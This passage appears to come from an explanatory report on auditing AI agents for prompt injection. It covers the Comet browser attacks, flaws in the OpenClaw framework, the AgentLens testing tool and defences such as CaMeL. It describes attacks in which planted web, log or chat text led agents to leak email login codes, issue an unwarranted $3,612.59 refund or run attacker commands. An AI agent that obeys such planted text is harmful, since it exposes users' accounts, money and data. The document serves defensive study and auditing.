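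The classifier also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Its F1 score fell to 0.788 on injections in parts of a page that the researchers had left out of training. According to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, the security company Lasso used standard techniques to get 36% of its attempts past the classifier within hours. That figure is for the classifier alone, and an injection that gets past it succeeds only if Comet's model then follows it.

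### Injections on real websites

Perplexity's researchers later replaced most of the synthetic injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 32,187 injections collected from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, plus 6,488 from the earlier benchmark, and assigns each to one of 24 types.

| Type of injection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
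| Role manipulation | 9,672 | 25.0% |
| Fake verification | 788 | 2.0% |
| Forged delimiters | 212 | 0.5% |
| Fake policy update | 197 | 0.5% |

Fake verification and fake policy updates resemble two of Trail of Bits' exploits. Chen and colleagues added both types because they often saw them on real sites. Forged delimiters were rare, though some injections of other types may also contain them, since each injection has only one label. Even so, the collection suggests that most attackers on the open web rely more on wording than on formatting.

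A new text classifier had F1 scores of 93.0 to 98.3 out of 100. It flagged 1.35% of harmless pages when they were in HTML, but 7.40% of the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format. An agent that read 300 harmless pages a day would get about four false alarms with HTML and 22 with Markdown.

Chen and colleagues also tested seven models as agents. The original injections succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts and revisions based on the agent's responses, the success rate rose to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.8% and 95.4% for the other five. Trail of Bits' testers had revised their pages by hand in much the same way.

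A separate classifier may help even when the agent's model can recognise attacks. In another test, models flagged 74% of the injections that they had followed while working on a task, so they could apparently often identify attacks when asked to look for them.

### What Perplexity fixed

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in Trail of Bits' post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". The post does not describe the fixes or report a second round of tests. Outsiders can download the first classifier and its benchmark, but they cannot use them to find out how Comet handled the original exploits at launch.

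Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a similar successful attack in August 2025, about a month after Comet's release, according to Tom's Hardware. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes an instruction hidden in a Reddit comment, which Comet followed when a user asked it to summarise the page. The assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply. The attacker could then take over the account.

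Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on August 13, and Brave published its account on August 20. Brave later added that further tests had shown the flaw was still not fully fixed.

Perplexity may well have blocked Trail of Bits' five exploits before launch, but the fixes did not remove the underlying weakness. A user who asked Comet to summarize a page could still have private email stolen. Trail of Bits recommends separating page content from the user's instructions, but Chaikin and Sahib report that Comet still passed both to the model without distinguishing them.

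### Paid audits and disclosure

A commissioned audit helps protect users because the testers can ask the developers how the product works, and the developers can fix problems before anyone relies on it. When Brave found the flaw in Comet, people were already using the browser, and they remained exposed while Perplexity worked on a fix.

The client also influences what the auditors examine and usually what they publish. Trail of Bits has released full threat-model reports on open-source projects such as Kubernetes and curl, but its post on Comet concentrates on successful exploits. The only failed attempt it reports is the warning with corrected spelling, and it omits the browser version and the model behind the assistant. Both companies benefit from an account in which the auditors found serious problems and the client solved them. Brave, a competitor, has its own reasons to criticise Comet,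 but it published dated retests, including one that contradicted its earlier conclusion that the flaw was fixed.

An audit also goes out of date. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) warns that a threat model covers only the risks present at the time of the assessment, and advises clients to update it whenever they add components or features. For an AI browser, a new model can change the results even if the rest of the code stays the same.

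*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 agents up to the end of 2025 and found no documented third-party testing of Comet. Trail of Bits had tested the browser in April but did not publish its post until ten months later, so anyone comparing AI browsers at the end of 2025 could easily have concluded that no outside firm had tested Comet.

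## Two academic studies of agent vulnerabilities

Trail of Bits' testers mapped and attacked one product by hand. Two academic studies from 2026 were broader in scope. Researchers at Texas A&M University classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw. Researchers in Singapore and China built AgentLens, a program that searches an agent's code for flaws and then runs the agent to see which ones an attacker could exploit.

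### Where the 470 flaws were

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers the advisories filed from January 31 to April 15, 2026. There were 73 by February 16, 150 from February 17 to 28, and 247 from March 1 to April 15.

The study classifies each flaw by the part of OpenClaw that contains it and by the stage of an attack at which an intruder would use it. The six stages, in order, are getting malicious content into the system, manipulating what the model reads, having the agent take actions, obtaining credentials, gaining wider privileges and doing the final damage. Five of them come from MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional attack methods. Suwansathit and colleagues added the second stage, which has no equivalent in ordinary software. They give the number of flaws for each part of OpenClaw but not for each stage.

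| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and authenticates them | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | Receives chat messages and checks who sent them | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's requests to its tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
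| Container boundary | Confines tools that run in a sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Installs extensions from other people | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads in a session | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | Cover the host computer, the model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | | 190 | 470 | |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The command policy was the largest group in February. It gained 31 advisories by April but fell to third because the gateway and channel input each gained more than 80. Researchers may have turned to other parts of the code, so the falling share doesn't mean the command policy had become safer.

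### One mistake, thirteen advisories

The study's detailed code analysis mostly uses the February figures, which include 35 advisories about channel input. Thirteen of these had the same cause. OpenClaw lets users list the people who may message their agent. For several chat apps, the code checked this list against the sender's display name or username, which the sender can change, as well as the permanent account number. A stranger could therefore take the name of someone on the list and give the agent orders.

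The developers knew about this behaviour. An automated test in the Telegram code confirmed that the agent accepted people by username, and the repair kept the test but reversed the expected result. OpenClaw also added a command that looks up the account number behind each username on an existing list, so that the repair would not lock out people the user had approved.

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the structure of the code more than individual programmers. OpenClaw had a separate adapter for each of 15 chat apps, and whoever wrote an adapter decided how it would identify senders. They argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. They see the same pattern throughout OpenClaw, which checks trust separately at each call site (a place where one piece of code calls another) and has no rule that applies to every request.

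Later discoveries support this diagnosis. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an analysis used OpenClaw's past advisories to write search rules for source code, and found five more copies of the display-name flaw in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. Discord and Matrix had already appeared among the original 13 advisories, so repairing one check in an adapter had left another vulnerable. OpenClaw has since fixed all five.

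Separate checks also allow modest flaws to combine into a serious one. In the study's main example, two flaws let an agent's request send the gateway's login token to an address the attacker chose. A third let anyone with that token change which commands needed approval. Together, the three flaws let an attacker go from a single tool call to running any command on the user's computer, and no check covered the whole sequence.

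The study's abstract describes this route as "unauthenticated", but it begins with a tool call from the model, so an attacker has to influence the agent first. A planted instruction in a web page could do that. Injection can therefore let an attacker reach flaws in other parts of the system. The command policy receives what looks like a legitimate request and has no information about why the model made it. The display-name flaw doesn't require an injection, because an attacker can exploit it by sending the agent a message.

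### Information that could act as instructions

The study describes four context-window flaws in which OpenClaw treated text as plain information although the model could read it as instructions. The text came from chat metadata, log headers, link names and file paths. The file-path flaw is the folder-name flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.15.

The chat metadata came from Slack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.2 could put a channel's topic and description into the system prompt. A colleague or guest with permission to edit the topic could therefore write in the most trusted part of the prompt. In the similar link flaw, OpenClaw inserted a link's title and address into the prompt without proper checks, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026).

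Log files are a less obvious route. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) describes how OpenClaw recorded certain headers from failed connections without cleaning them or limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore write to the log without logging in. The text had no effect until a model read it. Eye Security gives the example of a user who later asks OpenClaw for help with a technical problem, leading the agent to open its own log. A developer who traced only the text that goes straight into the prompt would miss this route, because the hostile text might be in a file for days first.

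Severity scores for such flaws can be misleading. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) rates the Slack flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, although its title refers to remote code execution. The folder-name flaw scores 8.6. The two scores use different versions of the rating system, but the Slack score is also based on a slight loss of privacy and integrity, while the GitHub Advisory Database's score for the folder-name flaw is based on serious damage. Both flaws put a stranger's text in the system prompt, so the possible damage should be much the same.

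OpenClaw began labeling messages from the user's other agent sessions as part of the fix for another advisory. Without the label, an attacker who had taken over one session could give orders in the next. The fix also records each message's origin and keeps messages from other sessions out of the text that the agent turns into memories.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose extending these records to every piece of text that enters the prompt, and having the framework consider an instruction's origin before it allows a tool call. They have not built or tested this. But a framework can only record where each text came from, not which text led the model to make a particular call. If the prompt contains both a user's request and a web page, the framework may only be able to detect that an untrusted source was present.

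### What OpenClaw accepts as a vulnerability

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, partly because of OpenClaw's rules for handling reports. According to its *Security trust model*, the developers act on a report of prompt injection only if the attack also bypasses a policy, authentication or the sandbox. Another version of the rules, apparently an earlier one, excluded all reports of prompt injection.

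The rule is reasonable because text can mislead every current model, and a report that only shows this again gives the developers nothing to fix. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* tells readers to assume that injection can manipulate the model and to rely on other protections.

However, the rules also exclude some harmful attacks. HiddenLayer's main demonstration would probably not qualify, because OpenClaw runs commands without approval by design and its policy treats the agent's memory files as trusted. An attack can therefore take over an agent in its default configuration without adding to the advisory count.

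The study categorizes flaws by location, which further reduces the share counted as injection. For example, the February group of channel advisories included unsanitized Slack messages that reached the agent. These messages could carry an injection, but the study counts them as channel input.

Some real attacks may be missing from the 470. The study describes a skill on ClawHub that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool and told users to install a helper program, which was malware. Someone reported it in an ordinary GitHub issue. OpenClaw's command checks did not apply because the user ran the program themselves, on the agent's advice.

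### What the number of advisories shows

The study says that researchers "filed" 470 advisories, but it probably counted only the published ones. Steinberger said in *State of the Claw* that OpenClaw had received 1,142 reports and published about 469. The developers had rejected many of the others.

OpenClaw later said that by April 30 it had received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some of these only stated that an agent can run commands. The figures come from the developers who made the decisions, so they do not show how many rejected reports an independent reviewer would have accepted.

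Other ways of counting would give different totals. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that OpenClaw's page listed 255 advisories on March 10, shortly after a security company had identified 170 without a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known vulnerabilities. Many companies' scanners search only for CVE numbers. A project can also publish the same flaw twice. GitLab (2026), for example, lists *GHSA-rcx4-77x4-hjx5* as a withdrawn duplicate.

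A high count is not evidence that a product is less safe than its competitors. OpenClaw is popular, its code is public, and its developers publish the flaws they accept, all of which can raise its count. The count also doesn't show how many flaws remain open. Gooding describes a public tracker that added the repaired versions after researchers warned that people could mistake the total for the number of unpatched flaws. The advisories are more useful as examples of the mistakes developers keep repeating.

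OpenClaw's developers consider a report quickly only if it includes the exact location of the flaw, a demonstration that works on a current version, and evidence of harm. According to their policy, many reports are AI-generated scanner findings, and the developers usually close those without a working demonstration. AgentLens produces such demonstrations automatically.

### How AgentLens tests an agent

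*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for developers who want to audit an agent before releasing it. The tool needs the agent's source code and settings, and a test environment where the agent runs with its normal guardrails.

AgentLens first builds a graph of the agent. The nodes are components such as the model connection, a tool or the memory. The edges show which component calls another, where data flows and what controls the order of steps.

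The tool then attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes, such as a missing check on web addresses. To find them, it searches public databases for flaws in similar components and has Claude Code inspect the source code with ten sets of instructions based on a list of common agent risks. It also attaches guardrails, such as a request for the user's confirmation, that it finds in prompts, settings, permission checks and approval steps.

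Next, AgentLens looks for paths from places where an outsider can supply text, such as an uploaded file, to sensitive operations, such as running a command or querying a database. It discards paths that lie wholly inside longer ones. If several have the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps only one. The remaining paths p get a priority score:

Priority(p) = 0.7 · V(p) − 0.3 · L(p)

V is the combined severity of the weaknesses on the path and L is the path's length, both scaled so that the largest value is 1. Long paths score lower because an attack has to get through more steps. The score only matters to auditors without time to test every path, and Lv and colleagues tested them all.

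For each path, a language model writes a test input and a conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent towards the sensitive operation. Several turns may be needed because some operations become available only partway through a task. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks the result against conditions the researchers set in advance for each type of flaw. Security experts then review the findings.

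### Forty-four confirmed flaws

Lv and colleagues tested five popular open-source agents, mostly used for programming, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model.

| Agent | Possible weak points | Paths tested | Flaws confirmed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
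| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 | 200 |

The tool confirmed 62.86% of the paths and took about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers so far: four in Aider, three in MetaGPT and five in Roo-Code. Several involve text that a programmer would not normally consider dangerous, such as README files, code comments, coding standards or replies from outside tools.

The number of weak points was a poor guide to the number of usable flaws. Goose had by far the most weak points, mainly because its tools accept outside parameters with little checking. Roo-Code had about a tenth as many weak points but almost as many confirmed flaws as Goose.

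These 44 flaws are not directly comparable with OpenClaw's advisories, because the same behaviour can have a CVE number in one project and not count as a vulnerability in another. One Roo-Code entry concerns malicious instructions in a README, and one Aider entry concerns a hostile coding standard that leads the agent to write unsafe database code. OpenClaw's developers might well close similar reports as prompt injection without a bypass.

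### Reading code and running it

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. Agent Audit uses static analysis, examining code and settings without running the agent. AgentFuzz runs the agent, as AgentLens does, but looks for a narrower class of flaws that a single message can trigger. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. On Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3.

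Agent Audit, which uses static analysis, reported dummy passwords in test files as exposed credentials because the code alone did not show that they were harmless. Static analysis also can't determine whether a model will call a vulnerable tool, or whether a guardrail will stop the call at that point in the task.

Running the agent is not enough either if the test never reaches the sensitive operation. AgentFuzz identified 171 routes through Aider's code to 44 sensitive operations. After the researchers removed the irrelevant routes, it wrote 30 opening messages, none of which reached its target. AgentLens did better partly because it could build up a task over several turns. When Lv and colleagues removed the multi-turn conversations, the graph, the weaknesses or the guardrail information, AgentLens found fewer flaws in each case.

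The comparison somewhat favours AgentLens because its developers ran all three tools and judged the findings, and because AgentFuzz was not designed to find flaws that take several steps. The headline claim that AgentLens finds 3.67 times as many flaws is based on Langflow alone.

Static analysis is the better method for some flaws, such as the display-name flaws in OpenClaw. Comparing two names gives the same result every time and doesn't require persuading a model of anything. According to VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, a single search rule found all five copies, and the other rules found nothing. Finding them by running an agent would have required setting up five chat apps.

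### What a confirmed run proves

A successful run proves that the agent can perform the forbidden action with its normal guardrails in place, which rules out many false alarms. But AgentLens also writes the user's side of the conversation, so the run does not prove that a stranger could cause the action in ordinary use.

In the detailed example from Aider, a README gives an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation. Cloud computers can obtain credentials from such addresses, so an agent shouldn't contact them just because an untrusted source says to. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page, but never checks whether the address is internal. In the test, however, the simulated user also told Aider to fetch that address. The run therefore confirms that the check is missing, but a real attacker would still need a user to request the fetch and approve it.

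Some of the other entries depend even more on the user. In one MetaGPT flaw, the agent reads a file outside its working folder when a user supplies the path. This could expose other people's data on a shared server, but on a personal computer the user could usually have opened the file anyway.

A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a guardrail may have blocked the attack or the test input may have been poor. When Lv and colleagues repeated the Aider test five times with the same graph, AgentLens found 7 flaws in four of the runs and 8 in the other. In each of those four runs, it therefore missed at least one flaw that it confirmed in the fifth. The 26 paths it did not confirm may include other flaws.

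### Estimating what AgentLens missed

Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so the share AgentLens finds cannot be calculated from the 44 confirmed ones. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and separately tested AgentLens on an OpenClaw version with 20 known flaws. It found 15 (75%) and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so the model's memory of published flaws does not alone explain the result.

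With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%. The flaws in the sample may also be easier to detect than average, since it includes only those that were already known, had clear consequences and could be reproduced by the researchers on Linux. If the 75% rate applied to the five agents, they would contain about 59 flaws, and AgentLens would have missed about 15 of them.

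Auditors could estimate the total number of flaws in an agent with the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two independent searches find a and b flaws, with m in common, the total is roughly ab/m. On Aider, AgentLens found 8 flaws and Agent Audit found 3. The estimate would be 8 if AgentLens had also found all three of Agent Audit's flaws, but 24 if it had found only one of them. Lv and colleagues do not report the overlap. Even if they did, the estimate would probably be too low, because two tools are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

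## What the audits share and where they differ

AgentLens confirmed 44 flaws in five agents, while HiddenLayer's testers took over one agent with a single web page. Both point to weak guardrails, but nobody can rank the two results because the auditors had different access to their targets and counted different things.

| Auditor and target | Commercial interest | Access | Method | Attacks run? | Measure of success | Repairs reported |
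|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer: OpenClaw | Sells injection protection | Public code, running agent | Hostile web page, design review | Yes | The agent ran the testers' script | Wider marker filter |
| Mint Security: OpenClaw | Sells a product that blocks risky agent actions | Public code | Tracing untrusted text | No | Inputs that skip the wrapper | Grok search results wrapped |
| Imperva: OpenClaw | Sells security products | Running agent | Instructions in contacts and locations | Yes | The agent ran a harmless script | Text moved out of the user's message |
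| Trail of Bits: Claude Code | Sells audits | Released program | Hostile tool server | Yes | The model used text that the user could not see | None for tool descriptions |
| Trail of Bits: Comet | Perplexity paid for the audit | Unreleased browser, help from staff | Threat model, hostile web pages | Yes | Gmail messages reached the testers | Unspecified fixes before launch |
| Nasr and colleagues: 12 defences | Some work for AI developers | The defences' responses and scores | Adaptive search, human contest | Yes | Share of scenarios broken | None |
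| Gray Swan: 13 models | Sells AI security, with AI developers as sponsors | Full conversations, model names hidden | Public competition | Yes | Share of attempts that succeeded, usually with the harm hidden | None |
| Texas A&M: 470 OpenClaw advisories | None apparent | Advisories and public code | Classification | No | Flaws in each component | Display-name checks |
| AgentLens: five open-source agents | None apparent, but the researchers tested their own tool | Code and settings | Graph search, generated conversations | Yes | Forbidden action with guardrails on | None |

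Of these nine projects, only the adaptive tests and the competition measured how often attacks succeed. Brave repeated its attack on Comet after a fix, and Mint Security checked some of its findings against a later version. No other auditor in the table reports repeating an attack after a fix.

Commercial interest seems to have affected the auditors' advice more than their findings. HiddenLayer and Trail of Bits both recommended something they sell, but anyone can check the claims about OpenClaw's filter and wrapper in the public code. The Comet findings are harder for outsiders to check.

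### From scope to retest

An audit of an agent usually goes through seven stages, although none of these cases documents all of them. The auditors first agree on a scope with the developer, or set their own if nobody has hired them. The scope should name the software version, the model and the settings, since each can change the result. It also has to define what counts as a vulnerability. Under OpenClaw's rules, an injection counts only if it also bypasses a policy, authentication or the sandbox, so auditors using different definitions could disagree about whether the same attack reveals a vulnerability.

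Next, the auditors draw a trust map of who can write to each component and what the component can do. They use it to trace how text written by strangers could reach the prompt and the tools. They have to include slow routes, such as a log that the agent might not read for days.

Adversarial trials show whether a model will follow planted text. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) paired attacked runs of Claude Code and Codex with clean runs of the same tasks, so that the planted text was the only deliberate difference. They confirmed 479 attacks. In one, an agent handling refunds read a false notice that an earlier refund had never arrived. It checked the order and the amount against genuine records, issued an extra refund of $3,612.59 and listed it in an otherwise complete report. Testers who checked only whether the agent had finished its work would have missed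 the attack.

The choice of user requests also matters, because an audit that tests only precise requests will make an agent look safer than it is. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted requests by how much they left to outside content and ran a fixed attack on an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more precise kinds of request.

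The auditors then rate the severity of each confirmed flaw. The rating should reflect what an attacker can make the agent do. Published scores, such as those for OpenClaw's Slack and folder-name flaws, do not always reflect this.

The auditors report the flaws privately, give the developers time to fix them and then publish, ideally with an advisory that lists the affected and repaired versions. The retest should cover variants of the original attack, because several of OpenClaw's repairs stopped one forgery but missed a similar one. It should also try each attack many times, since a model may resist once by chance.

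### Recurring failures

Many guardrails work where the developers installed them but don't cover every route by which text or commands reach the agent. In Mint Security's review of OpenClaw, shell output reached the agent by an unguarded route. Exact matching is a separate weakness. HiddenLayer's testers got a forged marker past OpenClaw's filter by changing a single character.

Developers also treat instructions in a prompt as if they were enforced. OpenClaw's system prompt instructed the agent to stay in its workspace, but no code kept it there. Enforcement that does exist can be off by default, which is why OpenClaw ran shell commands without asking.

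A check can also fail because it reads text differently from the component that acts on it. The GuardFall survey by the security company Adversa AI found this weakness in the shell command guards of ten of eleven open-source agents that were popular as of May 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*. If the component is a conventional program, developers can fix this by making the check follow the program's rules. They can't do this for a language model, because it has no published rules for the check to follow.

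Most of these examples come from OpenClaw, which accounts for four of the nine projects in the table, partly because its code is public. They show how guardrails fail, but not how common each failure is in other agents.

### Filters, training or outside limits

Auditors and developers disagree more about remedies than about the failures. Some want better filters and classifiers, and some want models that resist injections. Others want limits outside the model that hold even when it follows injected instructions.

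Filters and classifiers are easy to add to an existing agent, but they do much worse against attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues raised the attack success rate against the classifier PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini in six rounds of revision. PIGuard also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

A newer kind of check examines the action an agent is about to take instead of the text it has read. Liu and colleagues built one that uses a language model to trace where each part of a proposed action came from. It caught 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of harmless ones. Runs in their tests averaged about three actions to check, so if the errors were independent, the check would interrupt about one harmless run in five. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks on the checker, which has to read the attacker's text.

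Training a model to resist injections avoids most of these interruptions and protects every agent built on the model. But the training may not cover new kinds of attack. In one test in *The Framing Gap* (2026), attackers tried to extract a secret by reframing their request. They succeeded 32.5% of the time against a model trained with SecAlign, a published method, and 21.2% of the time with no defence. A framework developer who finds such a gap has to wait for the model's developer to fix it.

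Supporters of outside limits expect the model to be fooled sometimes and try to restrict the damage. Critics reply that these limits also prevent useful work and require someone to decide in advance what the agent may do. The best approach depends on the task. Someone whose agent sorts newsletters may accept an occasional mistake to keep the agent flexible, while a company whose agent pays invoices has more reason to restrict it, since a payment may be impossible to recover.

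### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed example of a limit outside the model. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) shared a description of it as a Google DeepMind design that treats language models as untrusted components. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

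Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague named Dana, whose address is in the notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts Dana's address, summarises the notes and sends the email.
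2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values such as the address and the summary. The planning model never sees these values.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as code receives the name of the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes these tags and policies.

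If the program computes z from x and y, with S for the set of sources and R for the set of permitted readers, then

S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The new value therefore has every source that either input had, and only people who may read both inputs may read it.

The first two steps fix the control flow, meaning which tools the agent can call and under what conditions. Text in the notes cannot add a step, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the notes. But it can still change the data. If a stranger has replaced Dana's address with their own, the program runs as planned and tries to send the summary to the stranger. The policy can block the email because the stranger is not among the summary's permitted readers.

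This protection doesn't require either model to recognise an injection. Forged markers or imitated reasoning may fool the quarantined model, but it has no tools to misuse. CaMeL would probably have stopped the main attacks on OpenClaw and Comet, in which the user asked for a summary of a web page, because a plan for that task would not need to include running a script or opening Gmail.

### What the protection costs

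*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original 2025 evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or repeating the user's request, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Two injections against CaMeL were counted as successful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that one was in a file whose payment instructions the user had told the agent to follow. The other was arguably a false alarm, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews and the benchmark's text search counted this as a successful attack.

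Later tests showed larger drops in the number of ordinary tasks completed. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found that CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Two other systems that limit an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, and attacks on them succeeded no more than 11% of the time for any kind of request. Ma and several co-authors also developed ROPE, so they had an interest in this comparison.

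Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete plan before they have any results. These tests used no policies, so the loss comes from planning in advance.

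CaMeL's policies can reduce task completion even further. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the policies. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on information from an untrusted file, which the policies forbid.

Some protection remains when the policies are turned off. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool that a normal plan would not include. In the other 47, the plan contained the steps the attacker needed, so security depended on the policies or on luck. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in three of 141 runs of those 47 combinations on one model.

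Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which lets the planning model mark a specific untrusted value as acceptable. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. Both exploited the task in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies.

Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at the result of each click before choosing the next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a separate branch for each situation it could foresee. Their system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's original developers, co-wrote both this study and the one by Peters-Gill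 and colleagues, so neither is fully independent, although both report substantial drawbacks.

### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL works poorly when the user wants the agent to take instructions from outside content, as OpenClaw's old heartbeat checklist and the Moltbook skill both had it do. In one run by Garby and colleagues, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction it found, so the file could again determine what the agent did. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies turned off.

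An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that an agent with a routine for closing such notices clicked it. A policy can't easily stop this, because a click at a given position has no meaning without the rest of the screen. Checking the screen with a second model did not reliably stop the attack either.

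CaMeL's quarantined model can still return false information. If planted text makes the model leave a deadline out of a summary, CaMeL delivers the incomplete summary as planned. CaMeL makes no forbidden tool call, but the user may miss the deadline.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. It also warns that several permitted information flows can combine into a harmful one. OpenClaw's display-name flaws would break the assumption about the request, because a stranger who passed as an approved contact could get the planner to write a program for them.

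A program can also leak a secret without sending it, because an observer may be able to work it out from the steps the program takes. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL can miss such a leak when a program skips a step, and that CaMeL's retry loop can reveal one bit per attempt. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so 20 attempts could be enough to reveal it. The attacker would still need the planner to write a suitable program, so this is more a gap in CaMeL's guarantee than an immediate danger.

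Using CaMeL for each agent in a group does not protect the whole group. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and summarized it in a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read an instruction that someone had planted in the database and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

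One defence gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter stops text from tools from entering the instruction channel. On a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, while Perplexity's adaptive attacks on the same model usually succeeded. The design of separate channels is therefore better evidence for them than the benchmark results, because it closes the only route used by the attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL.

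### Which failures official guidance would have prevented

Two sets of guidance from spring 2026 also favour limits outside the model. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) on June 3.

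The Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network limits, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. It describes CaMeL as an example of deterministic control. It recommends using both kinds but advises against relying on detection alone. The agencies also recommend injection filters but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks.

Several of their recommendations match failures that the auditors found:

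| Recommendation | Issued by | Finding it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally | Forum | Theft of Gmail messages through Comet |
| Limit the files and network addresses an agent can reach | Forum | HiddenLayer's script download and theft of keys |
| Put controls wherever information enters or leaves | Agencies | Moltbook posts reaching the model without a warning |
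| Make the system stop and ask a person when it is uncertain | Agencies | OpenClaw running commands without approval when it had no sandbox |
| Validate and clean every input | Agencies | Line breaks in folder names that added text to the system prompt |

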